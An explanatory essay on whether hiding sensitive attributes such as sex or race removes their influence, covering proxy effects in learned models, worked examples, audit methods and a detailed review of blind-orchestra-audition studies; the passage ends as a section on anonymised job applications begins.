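# Whether redacting sensitive inputs can remove unwanted influences from learned models

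## What redaction removes and how an influence can survive it

Redaction means hiding a fact about someone from the person or system making a decision about them, to keep it from influencing the decision. For example, an orchestra puts a screen between the candidates and the jury, an employer removes names from job applications, and a lender leaves race out of the data it uses to compute credit scores. The hidden fact is called the sensitive attribute. It can be sex, race, age, a political opinion, or anything else whose influence on the decision is unwanted.

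Many of these decisions now rest on learned models. A learned model uses a rule to predict a target from inputs. The inputs are recorded facts about each case, such as income or the words of a CV. The target is what the model should predict, as recorded in past cases, such as whether a borrower defaulted or what rating a manager gave. A training procedure searches for the rule whose predictions come closest, on average, to the recorded targets, and it gives weight to any input that improves the fit, whatever the reason for the improvement. The rule then stays fixed while an organisation applies it to new people.

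### Three routes to a decision

A sensitive attribute can enter a decision directly, as one of the inputs. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine a loan clerk who sets interest rates by salary and race. Deleting the race field prevents this clerk from using race directly.

The influence can also enter through a proxy, a remaining input that correlates with the attribute. The same clerk, handling online applications that do not state race, can charge more in certain zip codes. American banks also used location as a proxy, intentionally or not, when they denied loans to whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining.

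The last way an influence can survive redaction is through the target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime by neighbourhood from arrest records. Police make more arrests where there are more police, and segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race. A person with no recorded arrest may have committed a crime without being caught. A model that fits the arrest records perfectly therefore also learns where police patrolled.

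Redacting a sensitive input prevents it from influencing a model directly, but leaves indirect influences in place. Under the view called fairness through unawareness, redaction is enough, because a decision rule is fair if the sensitive attribute is not among its inputs. Kusner and colleagues, who give the standard definition, note that it began as a baseline for comparison. Its appeal is that anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs, and that it needs no theory of how race or sex affects anything else.

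The best-known objection is redundant encoding, in which the remaining inputs together reveal the attribute, so deleting it removes little information. The phrase comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), in an appendix entitled "Catalog of Evils". The appendix describes a decision-maker who replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice, and calls this a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". Its example is Facebook, where deleting the fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found that his male friends' preferences predict his own. The paper adds that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it.

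No hostile clerk is necessary, then. A training procedure that minimises error will build the substitute test by itself if the target rewards it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical employer has 200 employees, 100 of them in group A. Each past rating equals the employee's skill, minus 2 points if the employee is in A. The records contain a measure of each employee's skill, their group, and whether they attended a particular school. Skill has the same distribution in both groups and is unrelated to school attendance. In group A, 90 of the 100 employees attended the school, compared with 10 of the 100 other employees, so attendance matches group membership 90% of the time. The employer deletes the group field and fits a model to predict the ratings.

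Among the 100 people who answer yes, 90 carry the penalty, and ratings average 1.8 points below skill. Among the 100 who answer no, 10 carry it, and the average shortfall is 0.2. A model that minimises squared error predicts these averages, so it scores everyone who answers yes at skill minus 1.8 and everyone who answers no at skill minus 0.2. In group A, 90 people lose 1.8 points and 10 lose 0.2, an average of 1.64. Outside A the average loss is 0.36. The gap between the groups is 1.28 points, or 64% of the original 2. Ten employees outside A, whose ratings carried no penalty, now also lose 1.8 points because of the school they attended.

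*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an identity that explains how a sensitive attribute can still influence prices after it is removed from a model's inputs. The prediction of a model without the attribute equals the average of the predictions that a model with the attribute would make for each group, weighted by the probability of each group given the remaining inputs. Even without a group field, the model in effect infers each customer's likely group from the other inputs and prices accordingly.

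The general rule for this set-up takes a few lines. Let p be the share of people in A, and let q be the probability that a person is in A given the remaining inputs (0.9 or 0.1 above). The blind model subtracts 2q from each person's skill, so the surviving share of the gap is the average of q among members minus the average of q among everyone else. Write M for the average of q² over all people. Among people who share a value of q, a fraction q are members, so the members' average of q is M/p, and the non-members' average is (p − M)/(1 − p). Subtract:

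surviving share = M/p − (p − M)/(1 − p) = (M − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the variance of q, and the denominator is the variance of the yes/no attribute. So the surviving share of the gap equals the share of the attribute's variance that the remaining inputs explain. With one proxy this is 0.16/0.25, which is 64% again.

Adding a second proxy of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, raises the surviving share to 78%, or 1.56 points. In this case, q is about 0.988 when both answers are yes, 0.5 when they disagree, and about 0.012 when both are no. Weak clues accumulate in the same way. One item that matches group membership only 70% of the time carries 16% of the gap, which an auditor might accept. Ten independent items of that quality together carry about 73%, provided the model can combine them freely. Because of this redundant encoding, a review that checks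 inputs one by one can pass all of them and still miss the problem.

Grabowicz and colleagues derive the same result differently for their loan model. If race and zip code have a correlation of r, dropping race before training puts a weight of r on zip code. Since zip code is itself correlated with race at r, a fraction r² of the racial difference survives. In the example above, r is 0.8, so the fraction is 0.64.

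Real data behave roughly as the formula predicts. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took standard fairness data sets and changed favourable training labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group only. The models never received the sensitive attribute as an input. The researchers then tested the models on data with unaltered labels and measured the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly gave a favourable result. They also measured how well the other inputs predict the attribute, using the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

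In the four settings where that score was 0.93 or higher, corrupting all the favourable labels widened the difference by 0.27 to 0.47. In the two settings where the score was below 0.7, the difference hardly changed, rising by 0.04 in one and falling by 0.02 in the other. Data sets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so this comparison alone is suggestive at best. But the team also removed the most revealing inputs one at a time within a single data set, and the effect of the corrupted labels shrank as they did so.

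### Hiding the field before training or after it

If the group field stays in the data for the 200 employees, the training procedure can fit the ratings exactly, as skill minus 2 for members of A. The school item gets no weight, because the school adds nothing once the group is an input. If the same group value is then entered for everyone at scoring, each person's score is skill minus the same constant, and the gap is zero.

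Training-time redaction removes the attribute from the data before the model learns its rule, while decision-time redaction hides it from a model (or a person) whose rule is already fixed. In this example, training-time redaction leaves 64% of the gap and decision-time redaction leaves none, because a model trained without the attribute shifts the penalty onto other inputs correlated with it. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, argues for training with the attribute and hiding it at decision time, and several published methods do this. The attribute's contribution is then replaced by a constant, which can be zero, the full penalty or an average of the two. The choice of constant doesn't change the ranking, but it affects decisions that use a fixed cut-off.

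The school item's weight is 1.6 points when the group field is left out and zero when it is included. Auditors use shifts of this kind as a test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends putting the protected attribute back into an insurer's regression and concluding that any other variable whose weight changes was acting as a proxy.

The clean result depends on assumptions, and some of them are fragile.

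The penalty has to attach to the group itself. Suppose the old raters disliked the school and took 2 points off everyone who went there. Whether or not the model has the group field, it will learn to penalise the school, and a gap of 1.6 points will remain. Arrest records are plausibly like this, since where police patrol depends on the neighbourhood.

The group field has to be accurate. If one entry in ten is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the school, the field is only another 90% proxy for group, like the school. Training then splits the penalty between the field and the school, so holding the field constant afterwards still leaves a gap of 0.78 points.

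The training method must distinguish the two inputs. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, splits the weight equally between two identical inputs (Tschantz, 2022, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*). If the school matched the group perfectly, neutralising the group field would remove only about half the penalty. Lasso regression, a relative of ridge, might put all the weight on either input. The coefficient test is also unreliable when the training method can't distinguish the inputs.

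The rule that applies the penalty must also combine the attribute with a single score computed from all the other inputs, a requirement that Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) call separability in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*. Suppose raters gave credit for a degree to people outside A but not to people inside it. Scoring everyone as a member would then rank some pairs of applicants differently from scoring everyone as a non-member, and neither ranking is obviously the neutral one.

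Finally, the attribute must not be needed to correct for a distortion in another input. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that uses red cars as a sign of aggressive driving, although members of one race buy more red cars for reasons unrelated to how they drive. Suppose a colour score equals aggression plus 1 for members of that race, accident risk equals aggression, half the drivers are members, and aggression has a variance of 1. A linear model with both inputs subtracts the extra point and prices everyone correctly. A model trained without race overcharges members by 0.8 relative to others. A model that trains with race and then assigns everyone the same value overcharges them by 1, which is worse than leaving race out from the start. The target is unbiased in this example, so the unfairness comes from removing race.

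Redacting an attribute at decision time works better than redacting it during training when the attribute carries a penalty that someone added to the record. It can work worse when the attribute explains away a misleading input. It is often impossible to tell from the data alone which case applies.

### Recoverability, counterfactual tests and outcome gaps

Researchers measure what redaction has done in three main ways.

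Recoverability is how accurately someone can predict the sensitive attribute from the inputs that remain. It measures how well a model could infer the attribute, which Tschantz separates from how much the model uses the proxy that reveals it. In the example, if the old ratings had been fair, the school would still reveal the group 90% of the time, but the model would ignore the school. Accuracy can also be misleading, because for a group that makes up 3% of the population, always guessing "no" is right 97% of the time.

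An input that preserves little of the average gap can still have a large effect on a few people. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, considers an input that is one for some members of a group and zero for everyone else. If it is one for 5% of group A, it predicts membership with an AUC of 0.525, barely better than chance, and by the formula above it preserves under 3% of the average gap. But for that 5%, the model still subtracts the full 2 points. Sharma therefore proposes testing the most revealing value of an input instead of the average. A single cut-off for this test does not work across groups of different sizes, because a rule that flags an input once the probability of membership reaches 95% requires evidence about 32 times stronger for a group that is 3% of the population than for one that is half of it.

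A counterfactual test changes only the sensitive attribute, or only a proxy, and checks whether the output changes, to measure whether the model uses that input. Testing the attribute is useless if the model lacks that field, because there is nothing to change and the model passes automatically. Changing the school, a proxy, moves the score by 1.6 points. But when the model has two proxies, changing one moves the score by 0.98 and changing both moves it by 1.95, so a tester who changes one input at a time sees about half the effect.

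Researchers also disagree about what to hold constant when the attribute changes. Kusner and colleagues let everything the attribute causes change with it, which requires a causal model that they admit is a strong assumption. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, illustrate the same idea with a loan applicant whose other attributes all stay constant, which is a much easier test to pass.

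The outcome gap is the difference between groups in average decisions or error rates. It can be measured without access to the model's inputs, and it is what most people ultimately care about. But it can be zero even when the influence is at full strength. If members of A were on average 2 points more skilled, the penalty would exactly cancel their advantage and the average ratings would be equal. Ghili and colleagues use the term "double discrimination" for cases where a group outperforms despite discrimination, and report that it occurs surprisingly often.

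Conversely, average prices can differ between groups even if the protected attribute did not influence the pricing. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance price that depends only on one legitimate risk factor. The protected attribute adds no information about claims, but it has a correlation of 0.1 with that factor among the company's customers, so average prices differ by group. Another insurer with different customers could charge the same prices and have no gap.

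Analysts try to fix this by comparing similar people, but the result can depend on how they define similarity. If they compare only employees who went to the same school, the 1.28-point gap disappears, because the model treats everyone with that school alike. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) uses 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City to illustrate that omitting a relevant factor or controlling for an irrelevant one skews the estimate. Error rates can also mislead, since a model that copies the old penalty looks accurate when analysts judge it against the old ratings. When nobody recorded the attribute, analysts often guess it, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model whose output is independent of the best guess may still depend on the actual attribute.

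### Which influence is unwanted

People disagree about which influences should be removed. On a narrow view, the only objectionable influences are direct use of the sensitive attribute and use of proxies deliberately chosen to disguise it. On a wide view, any path from the attribute to the decision is objectionable. The hard cases are inputs that reveal group membership but are also legitimately relevant to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst on criteria that are "genuinely relevant" and also happen to be reliable proxies for class membership.

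Both views have problems. Grabowicz and colleagues observe that a business could defend almost any predictive input as necessary, so the narrow view would forbid little. Tschantz surveys competing definitions of proxy discrimination and concludes that weak proxies are so common that a precise ban would either cover an artificially small set of cases or disallow nearly all classification.

Part of the disagreement comes from classifying each input as either legitimate or a proxy, when the same input can be both. Žliobaitė gives a made-up example in which salary is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants, who tend to have less schooling. A model fitted without the immigrant field adds 128 for each year of education. On any ordinary view, 100 of that is a fair return on education. The other 28 comes from the immigrant penalty, and collecting more data does not remove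 it. Separating the two amounts requires the immigrant field, which redaction deletes.

American lending law has moved towards the narrow view. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that ends the "effects test" for credit. The rule has been in effect since July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the test had barred neutral practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even by accident, unless they served a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could meet. The official commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, now covers neutral criteria only where they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or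 disadvantaging people. A lender whose model had the 1.28-point gap of the worked example would probably be safe under that wording, since nobody picked the school in order to hurt anyone.

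## Orchestra auditions behind a screen

Orchestra auditions are the best-known case of decision-time redaction with human judges. Jurors arrive with their standards and prejudices already formed, and a screen hides the player's sex, race and identity. The screen hides far more than most redactions do, leaving jurors little to judge except the sound of an instrument. An employer who deletes the name from a CV still reads about schools, jobs and hobbies, any of which may be a proxy for sex or race. If hiding an attribute can control its influence on people, the effect should be easiest to find in screened auditions.

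### How a screened audition works

Until about 1970, music directors largely chose the players of the major American orchestras, often from among the male students of a few teachers. Over the next two decades, most orchestras began to advertise openings widely, include committees of musicians in the judging, and hold auditions behind screens. Boston had used a screen since 1952, while Cleveland still had none in 2000.

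*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes how orchestras audition players behind a screen. A candidate sends a résumé and often a tape, then plays live in up to three rounds (preliminary, semifinal and final). In a screened round, a heavy cloth that lets sound through, or something like a large room divider, hides the player from the jury. The orchestra's personnel manager gives each candidate a number, and nobody else knows whose number it is. Some orchestras roll out a carpet so that footsteps do not reveal the player's sex. Where there is no carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes while he makes the footsteps himself.

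Goldin and Rouse give several reasons to think that jurors cannot recognise the players. Candidates play short set excerpts for only 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves little room for a personal style. Orchestras generally have no standing committee that could get to know frequent candidates. Musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that jurors who guess a player's identity are usually wrong. Even if one juror guessed correctly, that would not settle the committee's vote.

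These reasons mostly concern a player's identity, and sex is easier to guess. In New Music USA's *Eyes Wide Shut*, a musician warns that a cough or a clacking heel can reveal it. One could measure recoverability directly by asking jurors to write down each player's sex and counting how often they are right, but Goldin and Rouse had only the interviews.

The screen also rarely covers the whole process. In the audition records studied, 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals used a screen, but only 17% of finals did. The winner then serves a probationary period without a screen.

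### The same musicians with and without a screen

Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight major orchestras, from the late 1950s to 1995. The records cover 7,065 people in 588 rounds, with 14,121 "person-rounds" (one for each musician in each round). They inferred sex mainly from first names. Because orchestras used screens in different years and different rounds, Goldin and Rouse could compare how women fared under each procedure.

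The simplest comparison goes against the screen. In auditions with a screen in every round, the share of women who won the job was 2.2 percentage points below the share of men, with a standard error of 1.2. In all other auditions it was 0.6 points above, with a standard error of 1.0. (A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about two standard errors from zero before they rule chance out.)

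Goldin and Rouse suspect that the screen encouraged weaker female players to try, which lowered the average standard of the women behind it. That is plausible, but they admit in a footnote that they could not show it. The gap also remains after they adjust for the year, the instrument and the orchestra. In preliminaries not followed by a semifinal, the screen is then associated with a loss of 6.7 points for women relative to men, with a standard error of 2.8. The claim that the screen helped women therefore depends on the pool of applicants having changed.

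To hold ability constant, they looked at musicians who had played the same kind of round both with and without a screen. The table gives the raw shares of these musicians who advanced or, in the finals, won. The last column estimates how much the screen changed women's chances beyond any change in men's. This estimate comes from a regression that gives each musician their own baseline, so only those heard both ways contribute to it. The regression also adjusts for the year and for features of the musician and the audition.

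| Round | Women: screen / no screen | Men: screen / no screen | Effect for women relative to men (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries without a semifinal | 28.6% / 19.3% | 20.2% / 22.5% | +0.111 (0.067) |
| Preliminaries before a semifinal | 20.0% / 13.3% | 8.3% / 0% | −0.025 (0.251) |
| Semifinals | 38.5% / 56.8% | 36.8% / 29.5% | −0.235 (0.133) |
| Finals | 23.5% / 8.7% | 0% / 13.3% | +0.331 (0.181) |

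The first row fits the paper's most famous claim, that the screen raises a woman's probability of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. The rise from 19.3% to 28.6% is a relative increase of 48%.

Three of the four effects are large, and all three are between 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors from zero. Goldin and Rouse call the first and last statistically significant, using a looser standard than usual. The semifinal result is also significant by that standard, but in the opposite direction. They suggest that juries who could see the semifinalists were deliberately advancing women. That may be so, but the paper's account would then be right only if unscreened juries held women back in the first round, favoured them in the second and held them back again in the third.

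The finals estimate is based on 67 person-rounds. Women won in 4 of 17 appearances with a screen and 2 of 23 without one. Men won in none of 12 appearances with a screen and 2 of 15 without one. The claim that the screen increases a woman's chance of winning a final "severalfold" is therefore based on six wins by women. If women had won one fewer final with the screen and one more without it, their success rates would have been 18% and 13%, instead of 24% and 9%.

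The preliminaries have larger samples, but all the unscreened ones in this comparison came from a single orchestra, so the effect of the screen is hard to separate from anything else unusual about that orchestra. Goldin and Rouse tried to separate them by looking at the three orchestras that had changed their procedure and comparing the same musicians at the same orchestra before and after the change. The effect for women was +0.041, with a standard error of 0.039.

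Even that regression implies something implausible, that the screen raised men's chances of advancing by 40 percentage points. A likely cause is that the regression pools different kinds of round. Musicians in an unscreened final have usually just passed a screened preliminary, so screened rounds look easier than they are. This needn't distort the comparison between women and men, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the result.

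The estimated effects on getting the job, the outcome that matters most to a musician, are close to zero. With all adjustments, a fully screened audition raised a woman's chance of winning relative to a man's by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. Since fewer than 3% of candidates win, the data are compatible with anything from a serious drop in a woman's relative chance to more than a doubling of it.

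Goldin and Rouse nevertheless conclude that screens explain about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires, from about 10% before 1970 to 35% in the 1990s. They assume that each audition has 30 candidates, a quarter of them women, and that a screen raises each woman's chance of being hired by 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying 7.5 women by 1.1 points gives about 8 points, a third of the 25-point rise. But the 1.1-point estimate comes from the regression without adjustments. With the adjusted estimate of 0.6 points, the same calculation attributes 18% of the rise to screens.

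Goldin and Rouse also used the published membership lists of eleven orchestras, which show who joined but not who auditioned. In these data, adopting a screen was associated with a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the probability that a new member was a woman, again about 30% of the total rise. The underlying estimate is 1.3 standard errors from zero. Their 1997 working paper had attributed between 30% and 55% of the rise in female hires to the screen, but the published article gives only the lower figure.

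### The dispute of 2019

The paper went almost unchallenged for nearly twenty years. Its abstract mentions large standard errors and a persistent effect in the opposite direction, but most people who cited it repeated only the 50%. In 2019 Pallesen examined its tables in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. He pointed out that the raw results favour men behind the screen, and that when the same musicians are compared, the effects swing from round to round. He found one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, 0.042 for the finals. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone were at work.) The 0.042 comes from a table of eight such tests, so he multiplied it by eight and got 0.33. He concluded that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that screens help women.

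This goes slightly too far. The eight tests cover four kinds of round, each with and without adjustments, so multiplying by four is fairer and gives 0.17. When Goldin and Rouse replaced their own judgement of each musician's sex with census data on first names, the estimated effect in preliminary rounds was +0.139 with a standard error of 0.066, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. But one result among dozens of estimates is weak support, and Pallesen's overall reading of the tables is sound.

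Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, took up the critique. He could hardly find the 50% figure in the paper's results, and he objected to making much of estimates with such large standard errors, according to Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*. Goldin and Rouse had defended their estimates as "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter. Gelman answered that a small, noisy sample will produce big numbers anyway (quoted in Hot Air, 2019). This is the most important objection. With a standard error of 6.7 points, only large estimates attract notice, and these tend to exaggerate the effect.

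Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute brought the criticism to a wider audience in the *Wall Street Journal*. Independent Women's *Another Look at Blind Auditions and Sexism in Orchestra Hiring* (2019) quotes her at length. She contrasted the paper with an Australian trial in which managers shortlisted fewer women when they could not see applicants' sex. She mistakenly writes that the musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen came from three of the eight orchestras. They came from all eight, and only the later test of orchestras that changed their procedure was limited to three.

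Goldin replied in an interview for Faye Flam's Japan Times column, *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). She said the 50% figure comes from isolating people who applied to both kinds of audition and applies only to certain stages. This matches the first row of the table above and explains where the number came from, which Gelman had questioned, but it doesn't address his objection about noise. Flam correctly adds that data too noisy to prove an effect don't prove there was none. The 95% confidence interval for the effect in the preliminary round runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 24.

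A reanalysis could settle some of this, for example by leaving out one orchestra at a time. But the orchestras gave access to their records on condition of confidentiality, because the records contain remarks about musicians who still play in the orchestras. Goldin and Rouse say they are not allowed to share the data. They also refer to the orchestras by letter, so outsiders cannot tell which one supplied the unscreened preliminaries.

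### Asian musicians

Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, used the public membership lists to ask whether screens also helped Asian players. They wrote to the orchestras' archives and worked out when eight of the eleven had introduced screens. They then identified Asian musicians by surname and compared each orchestra before and after its first screened preliminaries, allowing for differences between orchestras and the general trend from year to year.

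Screens were associated with an increase of 0.57 percentage points (standard error 0.14) in the Asian share of players, or about half a musician in an orchestra of a hundred. Among new hires, the increase was roughly fourfold, from a very low base, since none of these orchestras had an Asian player until the 1950s.

These estimates look much firmer than those for women, but the standard errors are probably too small. The first analysis treats 463 orchestra-years as independent, although an orchestra's membership barely changes from one year to the next. Timing is also a problem, because the Asian share began to climb around 1985, and by the end of 1986 Cleveland was the only one of the eight orchestras without a screen. For the decade with most of the growth, the analysis therefore compares Cleveland with the other seven.

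Fang and O'Flaherty also had no records of who auditioned. More Asian musicians may have applied once they expected fair treatment. Fang and O'Flaherty argue that this would still count as a benefit of the screen, since auditioning takes time and travel, and people who expect discrimination stay away. That is a reasonable view for an orchestra deciding whether to use a screen, but it means that a rise in hiring doesn't measure how biased jurors' own decisions were.

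The screen has not clearly helped other minorities. The League of American Orchestras' *Rethinking Blind Auditions* (2021) reports that musicians of Asian or Pacific Islander background rose from 5.3% of American orchestra players in 1980 to 9.1% in 2014. Black and Hispanic musicians made up 1.8% and 2.5% in 2014, and their shares did not increase significantly over the period. A screen can only affect how juries judge people who audition, so these figures cannot show whether juries treated Black and Hispanic candidates fairly.

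### French orchestras and the sex of the instrument

The American studies look for a single effect of the screen on all women. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (2024), Parodi, Périvier and colleagues expected the effect to depend on the instrument. In French orchestras, women hold about 1% of trombone posts and 85% of harp posts. If jurors picture a good trombonist as a man and a good harpist as a woman, seeing the candidates should hurt women auditioning for trombone posts and men auditioning for harp posts.

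An earlier phase of the project, *Listen without Seeing*, covered five orchestras in the Paris region and could not isolate the effect of the screen. The larger study has records of 322 competitions and 12,521 individual performances from 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021.

The main analysis excludes most of these performances. The researchers left out first rounds, where juries quickly weed out weak candidates and players who already work with the orchestra may skip the round. They also left out any round that followed an unscreened one, because the jury had by then seen the candidates and its bias could have affected who remained. The analysis therefore compares rounds in which the screen stayed up with rounds in which it had just come down. The researchers then kept one randomly chosen performance per musician, which left 1,339 performances, 44.7% of them by women.

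The method is a triple difference. The first difference is between women's and men's chances of passing a round. The second is between that gap with a screen and without one. The third is how the second difference changes from less female to more female instruments. If jurors who could see the candidates favored or disfavored women equally on every instrument, the third difference would be zero.

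The results are in log odds. The odds of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, and a logistic regression adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds. Let w be the share of women among the orchestral players of an instrument. Adding the published coefficients gives the log of a woman's odds relative to a man's:

with a screen: 0.57 − 1.53w

without a screen: −0.84 + 2.02w

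Jurors who can see the players favour the sex that dominates the instrument. When 10% of an instrument's players are women, a woman's odds are about half a man's without the screen and about 1.5 times his with it. When 75% are women, a woman's odds are nearly twice a man's without the screen and 0.56 times his with it.

The coefficient for the third difference is 3.55, with a standard error of 1.38. It is 2.6 standard errors from zero, farther than any of Goldin and Rouse's main results. When the model lets orchestras differ in strictness, the coefficient is 3.60.

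Each half of the finding is less certain than the difference between them. With a screen, the minority sex does better, but the slope of −1.53 has a standard error of 0.93, so chance could explain it. The researchers interpret this half as a survivor effect, in which girls who take up the trombone face years of discouragement and only the best and most determined reach an audition. Interviews in the later French article (Ravet, Hatzipetrou-Andronikou and colleagues, 2025, in *À l'aveugle ?*) give this some support. A male musician told them that women who win brass posts are well above the rest, and that the jury almost requires them to be better than men. His remark is also evidence of bias, since it describes what a woman had to do to convince a jury almost entirely of men.

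One of the main figures in Parodi and colleagues' paper does not match its coefficients. They write that when the share of women on an instrument rises by 10%, a woman's odds relative to a man's in an unscreened round are multiplied by 1.47. The unscreened slope of 2.02 implies a multiplier of 1.22 for a rise of ten percentage points. The 1.47 is close to the 1.43 implied by the triple-difference coefficient, which measures how much more the odds shift without a screen than with one. The direction of the finding is unaffected, but 1.47 overstates the bias in unscreened rounds.

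### Can a screened jury tell?

The French analysis assumes that jurors cannot tell a player's sex when a screen hides the player, and so judge only the quality of the playing. Like Goldin and Rouse, the researchers did not test this by asking jurors to guess.

Orchestras do not assume that a screen alone hides a candidate's identity. Ravet and colleagues collected stories of juries getting round the screen, including one about a mirrored ceiling. Women who auditioned in the early years recalled walking in heavy boots and leaving a juror's "bonjour" unanswered. Orchestras today lay carpet, forbid speech, and keep candidates and jurors on separate routes with separate toilets. Many also forbid players to warm up on stage, because a few notes can identify a player.

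If some information leaks despite the screen, and jurors who suspect a player's sex react as they do when they see it, their screened decisions will be more like their unscreened ones. The study would then understate the effect of hiding sex. In fact, the two sets of decisions favoured opposite sexes. Leaks could produce that finding only if jurors favoured the minority sex when they were guessing and the majority sex when they were sure, which seems unlikely. The comparison is therefore fairly robust to leaks. The survivor effect is less robust, because it assumes that screened decisions measure only quality.

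A second assumption is that musicians do not choose competitions based on whether there is a screen. Ravet and colleagues argue that posts are too rare for players to be selective, and that those who do choose go by the orchestra's location, prestige or repertoire. Goldin and Rouse's explanation of their raw results depends on the opposite assumption, that screens changed who auditioned. Both can be right, because American women in the 1970s were responding to a profession that was opening up, while French musicians after 2000 faced a screened first round almost everywhere.

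The more serious difficulty is that removing the screen reveals more than a candidate's sex. Jurors also see who has played with the orchestra as a substitute, who studied with them, and how candidates carry themselves. Staff at one fully screened orchestra told Ravet and colleagues that the screen prevents favouritism towards substitutes. If male brass sections mostly know and call on male substitutes, a preference for familiar players would look the same as a stereotype about women and trombones. Each orchestra also decides when to remove the screen, and those that keep it longer may have different juries. The statistical model allows orchestras to differ in how many candidates they pass, but assumes they all treat women trombonists the same way.

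The French study shows the effect of redacting everything except the sound, which includes much more than the player's sex. This matters little to an orchestra, since the screen blocks favouritism and stereotypes together, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how a particular hidden attribute affected decisions.

### An influence that averages out

According to Ravet and colleagues, open auditions put men at a disadvantage on two instruments, the harp and the flute, and women on ten, including all the brass and the percussion. They conclude that the screen mostly protects women. That count depends on treating the violin and viola as balanced. Women hold 56% of violin posts, close to the flute's 60%, and the coefficients imply that a female violinist's odds relative to a man's are 0.75 with a screen and 1.34 without one. Violins and violas account for 129 of the 325 competitions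 in the later version of the database. The model fits a single straight line through all the instruments, so its prediction for violins may depend heavily on data from instruments such as trombones and harps, but nothing in the published results justifies treating the violin as an exception.

The two lines cross where women hold about 40% of the posts. Women's average share across instruments, weighted by the number of candidates, is about 37%. On these estimates, the screen hardly changes women's chances relative to men's across French orchestras as a whole, although it changes them a great deal for a tuba player or a harpist. An analyst who compared only the overall success rates of women and men would conclude that jurors were ignoring sex. If American juries had similar preferences, an estimate that pools all instruments, as Goldin and Rouse's main ones do, would be small even with perfect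 data.

An overall rate can prove little about whether judging is fair, as the Leeds International Piano Competition shows. It introduced a blind round in 2023, partly because of research by the economist Karol Borowiecki and his colleagues. In *Break the vicious cycle of gender bias* (2024), Borowiecki calls the results remarkable: women made up 31% of both the applicants and those who advanced. But he gives no figures for earlier years, when the jury could see the pianists. Equal shares show fair judging only if the men and women who applied were equally good. If women drop out of competitions sooner after early failures, as Borowiecki's research found, the women who remain may well be better than the men.

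His main study does suggest that changing the jury is not a simple substitute for a screen. Across nearly 5,000 piano competitions since 1890, replacing an all-male jury with an all-female one was associated with a drop of more than 40% in a woman's chance of winning.

### Before and after the screen

Much of the selection happens without a screen. For one opening in 2014, the Metropolitan Opera received 208 résumés and heard 67 players in the preliminary round, according to Fang and O'Flaherty. Any bias in reading the résumés had already affected who was heard. French orchestras hear nearly everyone who applies, but of the 24 that answered Ravet and colleagues' questionnaire, only 4 keep the screen until the end, and 11 use it only in the first round.

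Most of those interviewed gave a reason for taking the screen down: they needed to see a player's presence and judge how he or she would fit into a section, perhaps for the next forty years. Those impressions may be relevant to the job, but ideas about what a trombonist looks like can also influence them. A manager at an orchestra that screens every round accepted that hearing only a sound means taking a risk on the human side, though she said a one-year contract gives the orchestra time to find out how the player fits in.

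Musicians also accept the screen more readily as a guard against favouritism than as a measure for women. Where managers proposed extending it for the sake of equality, many musicians took this as a slur on their judgement or a step towards quotas. The screen also has a practical use in the crowded first rounds, because jurors find it easier to stop a candidate after barely a minute when they cannot see the person.

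The best evidence that a screen changes decisions comes from rounds of French auditions held just after the screen was removed, and it concerns players whose sex is rare on their instrument. Nobody knows how much screens contributed to the increase in women in American orchestras. Goldin and Rouse's data are consistent with a large effect or none, and nobody else can examine the records that might narrow the range.

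## Job applications with names or criminal records removed

Removing names from job applications hides less than an orchestra's screen does, and the interview reveals the hidden facts. But it is easier to study, because an agency can remove the names from many applications and count who gets invited.

### Gothenburg, where hiding identity helped

From October 2004 to June 2006, two of Gothenburg's city districts asked job applicants to fill in a form about their education, experience and current job. The form told them to leave out anything that revealed their sex or ethnicity, including the name of their school or university, because that name would show where many immigrants came from. Managers used only these forms to choose whom to interview, and received the full applications afterwards.

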